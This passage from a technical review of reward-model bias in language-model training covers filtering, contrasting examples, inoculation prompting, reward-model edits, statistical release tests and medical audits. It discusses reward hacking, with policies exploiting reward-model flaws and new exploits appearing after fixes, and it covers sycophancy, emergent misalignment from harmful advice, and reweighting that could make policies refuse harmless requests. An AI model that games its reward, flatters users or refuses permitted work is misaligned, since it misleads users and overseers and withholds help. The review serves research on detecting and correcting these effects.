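Developers who reuse a model's answers as training examples can filter out those that show the unwanted behaviour, as OpenAI did with creature words. If 0.6% of the examples mention goblins and a filter catches 90% of those, the share drops to about 0.06%. The side effects depend on what else the filter removes. Suppose half the answers are playful, and goblins appear in 10% of the playful answers and 1% of the plain ones. Removing every answer with a goblin lowers the playful share only from 50% to about 48%. That share would fall much further if most playful answers contained a goblin. A filter also can't catch a trait that leaves no visible trace in the text, as in subliminal learning.

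#### Contrasting examples

Developers can also penalise the trait outside the intended condition, or add training examples in which both the condition and the trait are absent. These *contrasting examples* teach the model that the trait belongs only in certain settings.

The toy model of leakage shows what this can do. The log-odds of a pun were $s + t_{\text{in}}$ in the playful setting and $s + t_{\text{out}}$ in ordinary ones. Suppose the bonus raises $s$ and $t_{\text{in}}$ by 1 each, and the contrasting examples lower $s$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ by $c$ each. The log-odds then change by $2 - c$ inside the setting and by $1 - 2c$ outside it:

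| Strength of the contrasting examples, $c$ | Change inside | Change outside | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1 |

At $c = 0.5$, the leak disappears, but so does a quarter of the intended effect. Stronger contrasting examples make the model less likely to pun in ordinary answers than it was before the bonus.

Contrasting examples also give less protection in settings they don't cover. If a third kind of prompt, such as a message about a death, shares $s$ but appears in neither set of examples, the trait's log-odds on that prompt change by $1 - c$. At $c = 0.5$, half of the original leak remains. Contrasting examples should therefore cover every kind of prompt on which the trait would be unwelcome, including near misses.

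There is little direct evidence. One recent study penalised a behaviour when its trigger was absent and found little spread to plain prompts, but it had no control without the penalty, so the behaviour might have spread just as little anyway.

#### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

Contrasting pairs can also go into the reward model's training data. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 pairs from answers their counselling model produced during training. In each pair, the preferred answer had a high score and triggered none of the penalties, while the rejected answer triggered at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 original ones.

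The corrected reward model was about as accurate on held-out preferences as the original (78.6% compared with 78.5%). When a new policy was trained against it, quality again rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the exploits were different from those the first reward model had encouraged. This is good evidence that correcting a list of known flaws doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise, although it comes from one task and one proprietary reward model. Because the two accuracies were nearly identical, developers could have learned very little from an ordinary test of the reward model about which exploits would come next.

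#### Reweighting preference pairs

Instead of adding pairs, developers can change how much each existing pair counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) choose the weights by estimating how each pair affects the reward model's performance on a benchmark. They sample many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model and record two things for each version: its loss $\phi$ on part of the benchmark and its loss $\ell_z$ on a training pair $z$. (A loss measures how badly a model predicts the right choice.) The pair's *susceptibility* is

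$$\chi_z = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi,\; \ell_z - L\right)$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all training pairs. If versions that do well on the pair also tend to do well on that part of the benchmark, $\chi_z$ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

They applied this to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma reward model and RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. In its Easy comparisons, the right answer is longer or has more formatting. In its Hard comparisons, the wrong answer does. They chose weights to make the model worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones, so that it would rely less on style. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

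| Part of the benchmark | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | −14.0 | +14.2 |
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Safety prompts that deserve an answer | −44.1 | +14.2 |

Overall, the trade was roughly even, as intended. But the last row shows a serious side effect on safety prompts that deserve a full answer, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The reward model was then barely better than chance at scoring a longer helpful answer above a shorter worse one, such as a refusal. A policy trained on this reward model might refuse more harmless requests, though the experiment tested only the reward model.

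Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, and confirmed the link with an ablation. The reweighting tended to reduce the influence of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, but those pairs also teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, reduced the overall drop on Easy comparisons to 5.6 points and still gained 10.2 points on Hard ones, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

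### Naming the behaviour in the training prompt

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompt but not the reward or the examples. The system prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, and developers remove that instruction before deployment. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, so training changes the model's default behaviour less. Consistent with this idea, earlier experiments found that training on insecure code did not make models broadly misaligned when the prompt had asked for insecure code.

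To inoculate against the goblin habit, the training prompt might say "You compare things to goblins whenever you can." The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness but not for creatures, so it left the goblins unexplained. In GRPO, the instruction could also work by making the goblin bonus cancel out. If it makes the model mention a goblin in 99% of its answers, about 92% of groups of eight will contain only answers with goblins, and the bonus will have no effect in those groups. These are predictions about a trait bonus, while the main evidence for inoculation comes from training on harmful advice.

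O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to create a more reliable boundary. A system prompt in ordinary words may overlap with what users later write, so they marked a quarantined context with a new token that had no prior meaning to the model. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in that context but behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

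For one version of the documents, the rate of harmful advice fell to 21%, compared with 49% for a control model that had the same system prompts but had never seen the documents. Misalignment on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. The control shows that a strange label in the prompt isn't enough unless the model has learned what it means. Harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose, still carried over. This matters for a trait bonus because developers want to contain the stand-in without losing the trait.

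However, the quarantine was incomplete, because prompts that resembled the training prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers even when the token was absent. The benefit also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall. It reduced harmful advice more, had about the same effect on broader misalignment and preserved the harmless features better.

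Inoculation is therefore a promising way to reduce spread, but it doesn't contain it completely, so an audit should include prompts that resemble the training instruction as well as plain ones. Developers also have to know about a behaviour before they can name it in an instruction. OpenAI could have inoculated its model against goblins only after someone noticed that the reward favoured them.

### Editing weights and activations

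Several recent methods correct a trained reward model without retraining it. *BiasReducer*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), edits only the last step of the calculation. In most reward models, that step multiplies a list of features $h$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds the results to produce the score. The method finds a direction $C$ in the features that tracks an attribute such as length, and removes some of the weight along it:

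$$w' = w - \lambda \, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C} \, C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer changes along $C$. Removing the direction for one attribute has side effects when that direction overlaps with something useful. In a made-up example, suppose the first feature tracks length and the second tracks helpful detail, with a weight of 1 on each. If longer answers tend to be more detailed, the direction for length might be $(1, 0.5)$. Removing it changes the weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(-0.2, 0.4)$. The reward for detail has fallen by more than half, and the model now slightly penalises length.

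BiasReducer chooses $\lambda$ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs doesn't fall by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues then used the edited version of a Mistral reward model to train two small policies with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results:

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
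| Qwen | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

These are among the better results of any fix, since verbosity and sycophancy both fell while quality stayed the same or improved. But the method was built to correct both biases, so the results are only weak evidence about off-target features. The main results don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two things the length penalty damaged. A large loss of accuracy would lower the quality ratings only if the rater noticed the errors.

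Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervene earlier in the network. They identify neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words copied from the prompt. When the reward model scores an answer, they hold those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median activity to reduce the feature's influence on the score.

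They compared this with a length penalty and with the correction from Huang and colleagues. Each version of the reward model labelled preference pairs, and a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the labels:

| Reward model (GRM, 2 billion parameters) | Mean answer length | Exclamation marks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1,538 | 0.50 |
| With a length penalty | 1,194 | 0.66 |
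| With the length correction | 1,446 | 0.62 |
| With the neurons held fixed | 1,511 | 0.49 |

Both fixes for length made the trained model use more exclamation marks, which is consistent with substitution. But with a second, larger reward model, exclamation marks stayed the same or became slightly rarer. The increase may be partly chance, because the benchmark that supplied the test questions is small.

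Holding the neurons fixed barely changed the number of exclamation marks with either reward model. Answers became about 2% shorter with the smaller reward model and hardly changed in length with the larger one. A fix that changes so little is unlikely to disturb much else, so comparisons of side effects are fairest between fixes that reduce the target bias by the same amount.

Developers can also restrict how the policy's weights change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In the judge experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, a LoRA-trained model wrote answers of about 1,630 characters, compared with 3,870 when they trained all the weights, and scored almost the same. With an ensemble of two judges, LoRA also kept answers much shorter, but the score fell from 0.330 to 0.295. Restricting the weights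 limits useful changes along with unwanted ones, so developers lose more when full training would have improved the model more.

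## Can the spread be bounded before release?

Before releasing a model, developers want to know that a trait bonus, or the fix for one, hasn't changed other outputs by more than a stated amount. They can bound how often a named trait occurs by counting it in sampled answers. They can bound every trait at once through the KL divergence, though this still permits large increases in rare traits. To certify that a fix removed a bias without creating another, they have to train a model with the fix and measure its answers.

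### Counting a trait that never appears

Suppose developers sample 3,000 answers to ordinary prompts and find no goblins. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\log 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 answers the limit is about 0.1%. On a service that gives ten million answers a day, that allows up to 10,000 answers with goblins daily.

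The 5% risk of error applies to one trait. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 50 traits, the Bonferroni correction lowers the risk for each to 0.05/50, or 0.001. The 3 in the formula becomes the natural log of 1,000, or 6.9, so the developers need about 6,900 answers. They can check the same answers for every trait, so testing 50 traits takes only 2.3 times as many answers as testing one.

However, a test that allows no occurrences can fail a model that is well under the limit. A model that mentions goblins in 0.02% of answers, a fifth of the limit, would fail the 3,000-answer test 45% of the time. If developers instead sample 10,000 answers and allow up to four that mention goblins, they can still conclude with 95% confidence that a passing model's rate is below 0.1%, and the model in this example would pass 95% of the time.

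Even a low limit on the rate can allow high leakage. If goblins appeared in 0.01% of ordinary answers without the bonus, a rate of 0.1% would be a tenfold increase. If the bonus changed the log-odds by 2 inside the intended condition, the leakage ratio could then be as high as 1.15. Cases the judge misses raise the limit further. If a judge catches only 80% of real cases, finding none in 3,000 answers limits the true rate to 0.125% rather than 0.1%.

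The main assumption is that the sampled prompts resemble the ones users will send. Suppose the model jokes in half of its answers to messages about a death, and such messages make up one prompt in 1,000. Even a random sample of 3,000 prompts would then contain no such joke 22% of the time. Developers who care about bereaved users therefore need a separate sample of messages about a death. Sampling also can't bound the spread to traits that nobody checked for.

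### Forecasting the worst prompt

Some prompts are far more likely than others to bring out a behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues use this to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more prompts than developers can test (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

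Their method converts each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In a made-up example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.1% ($10^{-3}$) chance of producing a goblin, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% ($10^{-2}$) chance. The tenfold increase in prompts divided the exponent by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives $10^{-1.33}$, or 4.6%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and once more gives 13% for the worst of 100,000.

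Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some were much further off, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

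The method would suit a trait that does harm mainly on a few prompts, such as joking, which could hurt a bereaved user. But measuring small elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computing. If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing an answer that mentions goblins, developers would need about 10,000 answers to see ten that do. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword directly from the model, which is harder to do for jokes because they can take any form.

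*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts from estimates that take less compute for each prompt. Its test used 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, and the forecasts matched the checking results well. This was a fairly easy test because the checking set was little more than twice as large as the fitting set. If the split was random across paraphrases, as the description suggests, nearly every request also had a version in both sets.

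Both methods assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. They produce forecasts rather than limits, and someone still has to name the behaviour.

### What a KL limit allows

The KL divergence doesn't require a list of traits, because it compares the whole distribution of answers from two models. The *data-processing inequality* connects it to any single trait. If the outputs of two models go through the same procedure, the divergence between the results can't exceed the divergence between the original outputs. Sorting answers into those with and without a goblin is such a procedure. If the rate is $p$ in the comparison model and $q$ in the new one, then

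$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

The inequality also holds for rates and divergences averaged over the same prompts.

Suppose the mean divergence is 0.02 nats per response, which sounds tiny, and goblins originally appeared in 0.1% of answers. For a new rate of 1.2%, the first term is 0.012 × log 12, or 0.0298, and the second is −0.0109. They add up to 0.0189, which is within the limit. A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore can't exclude a twelvefold increase. The table gives the highest rate that each limit allows:

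| Mean KL divergence per response | Starting rate 0.1% | Starting rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 nats | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 nats | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 nats | 13% | 8.6% |

These worst cases are plausible. The optimal response to a goblin bonus is to raise the odds of a goblin and keep everything else in proportion, which is also how to raise the goblin rate with the least KL. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.25 on ordinary prompts would raise the rate from 0.1% to 1.2% and add only 0.019 nats of KL.

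An average can also hide a large change on a few prompts. A mean of 0.02 nats could come from 2 nats on one prompt in 100 and none on the rest, and 2 nats is enough to raise the goblin rate on those few prompts from 0.1% to 39%. Developers should therefore measure the divergence separately for each group of prompts. They should also check whether a figure is per token or per answer, because 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.3 nats over a 300-token answer, well above 0.02 nats per answer.

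A KL limit can rule out large changes in common behaviour without anyone having to name the behaviour. But a limit strict enough to usefully bound changes in rare habits would also block many of the improvements developers want from training.

### Reward error and regret

The damage can be measured as *regret*, which is how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best possible policy would. A developer can't in general bound regret earlier by showing that the reward model has a low average error. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved this, and showed that low average error can still come with high regret when training includes a KL penalty.

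Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one strange kind of answer, which it scores 2 points too high. The reference policy produces that answer once in 100,000 times, so the average error on its outputs is 0.00002 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, the extra 2 points multiply the answer's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The optimal policy then gives the strange answer 99.98% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 11.5 nats, so the penalty is 1.15 points, less than the 2 points gained.

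A more encouraging result is a guarantee that Lamparth and colleagues credit to Laidlaw and colleagues (2025). It applies when training keeps the policy close to the reference policy and the proxy reward correlates with the true one. An elementary version of such a guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which is the variance of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference policy's answers. This divergence gives much more weight than KL to answers that training has made many times more common.

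Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference policy's answers. Measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy then consists of $r$ times the true reward plus an unrelated error of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Training can exploit that error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for each unit of its size, so

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

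With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.43. At the same correlation and proxy gain, the guaranteed rise falls to zero once $\chi^2$ reaches about 5.3. The guarantee also depends on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which developers can only estimate. It applies to overall quality and doesn't limit changes in individual traits. If users neither like nor dislike goblins, the true reward could rise by the guaranteed amount while the model mentions goblins far more often.

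Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, offer a guarantee about the reward model itself. They assume that hidden factors, some of them spurious, generate each text, and they prove that if the data vary enough, one can recover the genuine factors and train a reward model on those alone. One version requires a label for the spurious attribute, such as whether an answer mentions a goblin, and treats a factor as genuine only if it is statistically independent of that label. If playful answers mention goblins more often, playfulness would fail this test, and the method would discard the trait that developers wanted to reward.

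The other version needs no label and relies on differences between raters. Every rater must respond to all the genuine factors, and no spurious factor may influence every rater. If one rater likes goblins and another likes long answers, the method can discard both preferences, but if every rater likes goblins, it can't tell that preference from a real value. In both versions, the guarantee covers what the reward model responds to and doesn't limit what the trained policy will do.

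### Why a fixed audit can't certify a fix

When developers correct a reward model, they usually check the correction on a fixed audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can reliably distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects (Theorem 3.9). A small example, adapted from their proof, shows why.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, but only accuracy matters to users. Developers remove the points for length. The three features are uncorrelated in their audit set, where the corrected reward model shows no length bias. The developers then use this reward model to train one of four starting models, with $\beta = 1$. All four have bell-shaped distributions of each feature and differ only in how length correlates with the other two.

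Under these conditions, rewarding length makes answers one standard deviation longer and shifts every other feature by its correlation with length. Removing that reward undoes the shift:

| Starting model | Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence from the fix | Change in accuracy from the fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
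| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more overconfident |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias displaced, and worse answers |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In model C, longer answers contain more hedging and are more often right, so removing the reward for length makes the model more confident and less accurate. The small Llama model changed in a similar way under a length penalty.

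The audit gives the same result in all four cases because it uses the same answers and the same two reward models each time. Knowing the true accuracy of every audited answer would not help tell the cases apart, since that is also the same in all four, and neither would adding more questions. RewardBench, RewardBench 2's headline accuracy and RM-Bench are all scores of this type.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a fix halves every score, the reward model ranks all answers in the same order, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the policy behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled. In the earlier example of a bonus for puns, halving every score would lower the final pun rate from 6.9% to 2.7%. The fix would seem to have targeted the trait, when it had only weakened the training as a whole. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the scores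 before and after a fix, which would reveal this.

The theorem shows that audits can mislead, but not that they usually do. It also assumes that the audit set differs from the starting model's own answers. If developers instead audit a large sample of the starting model's answers and know $\beta$, they can weight each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimal policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model almost never gives. In the strange-answer example, an audit of 3,000 answers would probably not include the strange answer at all.

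Some evidence suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

### What would certify one

To test a corrected reward, developers train one model with it and another with the original reward, then compare the distributions of the two models' answers. They judge the correction by the change in true quality and in each off-target feature.

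| True quality | Off-target features unchanged | At least one off-target feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful fix | Improvement with a displaced bias |
| Stays the same | No effect | Displaced bias |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful displaced bias |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is sufficient (Theorem 3.10). The proof is short because they define the outcomes by these same two changes. Measurement is harder because nobody can directly observe the true quality of open-ended answers. A judge that shares the reward model's criteria may also share its mistakes, so they advise using an independent one.

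None of the 30 published fixes that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed met this standard, and none of the studies measured the trained model's confidence, which a length penalty is likely to affect. Benchmarks that do test the trained model, such as Chatbot Arena, estimate quality but don't track off-target features. The survey doesn't show that the 30 fixes failed. In two of the five cases where quality fell, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests.

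A certificate of this type has limits even when developers do everything right. It compares averages, so it can miss a change that does not affect the average. If a model used to state 80% confidence in every answer and now states 65% in half of them and 95% in the rest, the mean is still 80%. The certificate also covers only the features that developers measured, so Lamparth and colleagues say that the claim should be limited to "no substitution within the measured panel".

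For the tolerance, Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes too small to distinguish from noise, and treating a bias as displaced if the change in any one feature exceeds that threshold. With 50 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, this rule would reject a harmless fix 92% of the time. A smaller sample also raises a noise-based threshold, so a developer could pass by collecting less data.

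### A release test

These results suggest a test that developers could run before releasing a model trained with a trait bonus. It is a synthesis, not an established standard. They would write down each part before training starts:

| Part | What to decide | Example for a Nerdy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Where the bonus applies, and which groups of prompts outside it to test | The Nerdy prompt; outside it, ordinary requests, requests for a little humour, and messages about a death |
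| Trait panel | Every behaviour to measure | 50 traits, including jokes, suspected stand-ins such as creature words, length, confidence, sycophancy, refusals and accuracy |
| Tolerance | The largest acceptable rate or change for each trait in each group | No more than 0.1% of answers to bereaved users contain a joke |
| Sample size | Enough answers to establish that each trait is within its tolerance | About 8,000 answers per group |
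| Reference policies | The models to compare with | The starting model and a paired run without the bonus, repeated from a second starting model |

The model passes only if the upper confidence limit for every trait is below its tolerance. A small sample makes passing harder because its confidence intervals are wider. The sample size of 8,000 comes from the zero-occurrence formula. Fifty traits in three groups make 150 limits, so each limit is allowed an error risk of 0.05/150, or 1 in 3,000. Dividing the natural log of 3,000 by the 0.1% tolerance gives about 8,000. Traits that already occur regularly, such as refusals, need a tolerance for the increase over the paired run and usually a larger sample.

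Counting how often each word appears across all answers and measuring KL for each group would add some protection against traits missing from the panel. Neither gives a useful bound on a rare habit that nobody thought to test for, but the word counts might have revealed the frequent mentions of goblins.

The second starting model matters because the same reward can affect different models differently, as in the four-model example. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using two models from different lineages. To save computing power, they would also accept best-of-N selection instead of reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selection can reveal a stand-in or a displaced bias, but it can't reveal leakage, because choosing among a model's answers doesn't change its weights. Testing for leakage requires at least a short training run, and the model developers intend to release still needs its own test.

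If quality falls when the test is run on a fix, developers can try applying only part of the fix. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if some fraction of it works better than no fix, the full fix was too strong. If no fraction helps, the fix probably removed something useful.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. A model with a true joke rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test at 95% confidence. If developers try 20 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. They should therefore keep a set of prompts that they use only for the final decision, and replace it after a failure.

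A pass also applies only to the model tested. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it learned to mention goblins from its training examples. Its developers would have needed to rerun the test with the old trait panel, even though they had already retired the personality.

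## Do these audits work for medical advice?

Researchers developed most of these audits on general chatbot answers. An audit can transfer to medical advice in three senses. It *runs* if people can apply it to medical answers and get a result that makes clinical sense. It *detects* if it finds a bias known to be there, usually because researchers planted it. It *predicts* if its result indicates what will go wrong once developers train a model against the reward.

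Recent medical studies mostly show that audits can be run. Their evidence that audits detect bias is mixed, and they offer little evidence that audits predict worse advice. For example, researchers can run a test for length bias on almost any medical reward model by lengthening an answer and comparing the scores. To check that the test detects the bias, they can see whether it flags a reward model trained to favour long answers. To show that it predicts worse advice, they would have to train policies against several reward models and find that the flagged ones lead to worse advice.

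### Features that should sometimes change the answer

A counterfactual pair reveals a bias only if the changed attribute should not matter. That is a safe assumption for goblins, and often for length in casual chat, but in medicine a good answer may depend on the attribute.

An answer about a drug may be long because it lists the people who shouldn't take it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the example of loperamide, a common remedy for diarrhoea that doctors avoid if the patient also has a fever. A reward model should prefer an answer that includes this warning, but in a length test this would count as a preference for the longer answer. Hedging raises the same problem. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested penalised expressions of uncertainty. If a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, the hedged diagnosis is the correct one, and such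 a penalty pushes the policy towards false confidence.

A patient's sex or ethnicity can matter too. Rheumatoid arthritis is two to three times as common in women as in men. Suppose certain symptoms give a man a 10% chance of having it. If the disease is three times as common in women and everything else is equal, the odds triple from 0.11 to 0.33, so a woman with the same symptoms has a 25% chance. An audit that counted any difference between the two estimates as bias would flag them even though both are correct. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a severe skin reaction in people with a gene variant that is much more common in parts of Asia than in Europe. A doctor may therefore reasonably order a genetic test for one patient and not for another because of their ancestry.

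Changing the patient means changing the prompt, whereas an ordinary counterfactual pair changes the response. Only score differences within one prompt affect training, so auditors need two answers for each patient. To test whether a reward model favours aggressive treatment for the young, they can compare how far it scores above cautious treatment in each version of the case:

$$\left[ r(x_{\text{young}}, y_{\text{aggressive}}) - r(x_{\text{young}}, y_{\text{cautious}}) \right] - \left[ r(x_{\text{old}}, y_{\text{aggressive}}) - r(x_{\text{old}}, y_{\text{cautious}}) \right]$$

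Suppose aggressive treatment scores 2.0 and cautious treatment 1.0 for a 23-year-old, and the scores are 0.5 and 1.5 for an 83-year-old. Aggressive treatment scores 1.0 higher than cautious treatment for the younger patient and 1.0 lower for the older one, a shift of 2.0. Deciding whether this shift is a bias requires medical judgment, since younger patients often tolerate aggressive treatment better. A clinician has to specify which other details of the case must stay constant and how the scores should change with age, if at all.

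The audit also needs pairs in which the attribute should matter. A reward model that ignored sex would pass every test where sex is irrelevant, but it could still give a high score to an answer that prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, without asking whether the patient might be pregnant.

### Shorter answers under two graders

Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested a medical question-answering system made by their employer, TietAI, on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases that OpenAI selected from clinicians' conversations. The benchmark scores answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the benchmark subtracts about 0.03 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000.

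To avoid the penalty, Cruz and Rey-Blanco capped answers at 3,000 characters. They told the system to cut padding but keep drug doses, warning signs and other clinical details. They then scored the old and new versions with two graders:

| | Longer answers | Shorter answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 | −1,594 |
| Score from GPT-5.4 | 0.617 | 0.627 | +0.011 |
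| Score from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.677 | 0.659 | −0.019 |

Shortening the answers helped under one grader and hurt under the other. Both changes are smaller than the standard error of about 0.02, so either could be chance. (A footnote in the paper gives the Gemini change the other way round, but its table of results shows a fall.)

At these average lengths, cutting 1,594 characters reduces the length penalty by about 0.047 points, but the GPT-5.4 score rose by only 0.011. If that score includes the penalty, as the paper implies, the score on the clinical criteria fell by about 0.036. The shorter answers would then have scored higher only because the penalty was smaller, and would have lost some of their medical content.

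Answers under 2,000 characters scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the gap to missing clinical details, though different questions may also call for answers of different lengths. Developers who treated every preference for length as a bias could push a medical model towards the answers that scored worst. The length test can be run on medical advice, but its result depends on the grader and on how many points brevity is worth.

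### What clinicians prefer and what they consider safe

Developers can train a medical reward model on clinicians' preferences, so an audit can begin by checking those preferences. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined whether clinicians prefer the answers they consider safe, using 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries. In each comparison, a clinician chose between two answers to a medical question without knowing which of 13 language models had written them.

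The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (agreeing with the facts and current guidelines). A score of −1 or −2 marked misleading or unsafe content.

For 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues had both a clinician's choice and the same clinician's scores for the two answers. Their published rates imply this breakdown:

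| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Equal scores | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the available criteria.

Elhassan and colleagues' table supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. When clinicians gave one answer a higher harmlessness score, they preferred that answer 93% of the time, so direct conflict between preference and safety was rare. The larger problem is that the two answers tied on harmlessness in 42% of comparisons. In those cases, the clinician's choice doesn't show which answer is safer, and a reward model can learn only from other differences, such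 as clarity or length. Ordinary preference data don't identify these ties.

The 93% may also be too high. The same person made both judgments, and a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything.

To see what drove the choices, Elhassan and colleagues predicted them from different sets of features. They measured fit with a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than chance and approaches 1 as predictions improve. It was 0.55 for harmlessness and accuracy, 0.59 for length, clarity and completeness, and almost zero for refusing or referring the patient elsewhere. With every feature included, it was 0.73.

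They call length, clarity and completeness surface features and note that these explain slightly more than safety does. But completeness is partly a safety matter, since an answer that omits a warning sign may be dangerous. The two sets also overlap a lot. Adding the surface features to the safety scores improves the fit by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features improves it by 0.14, so neither set clearly dominates.

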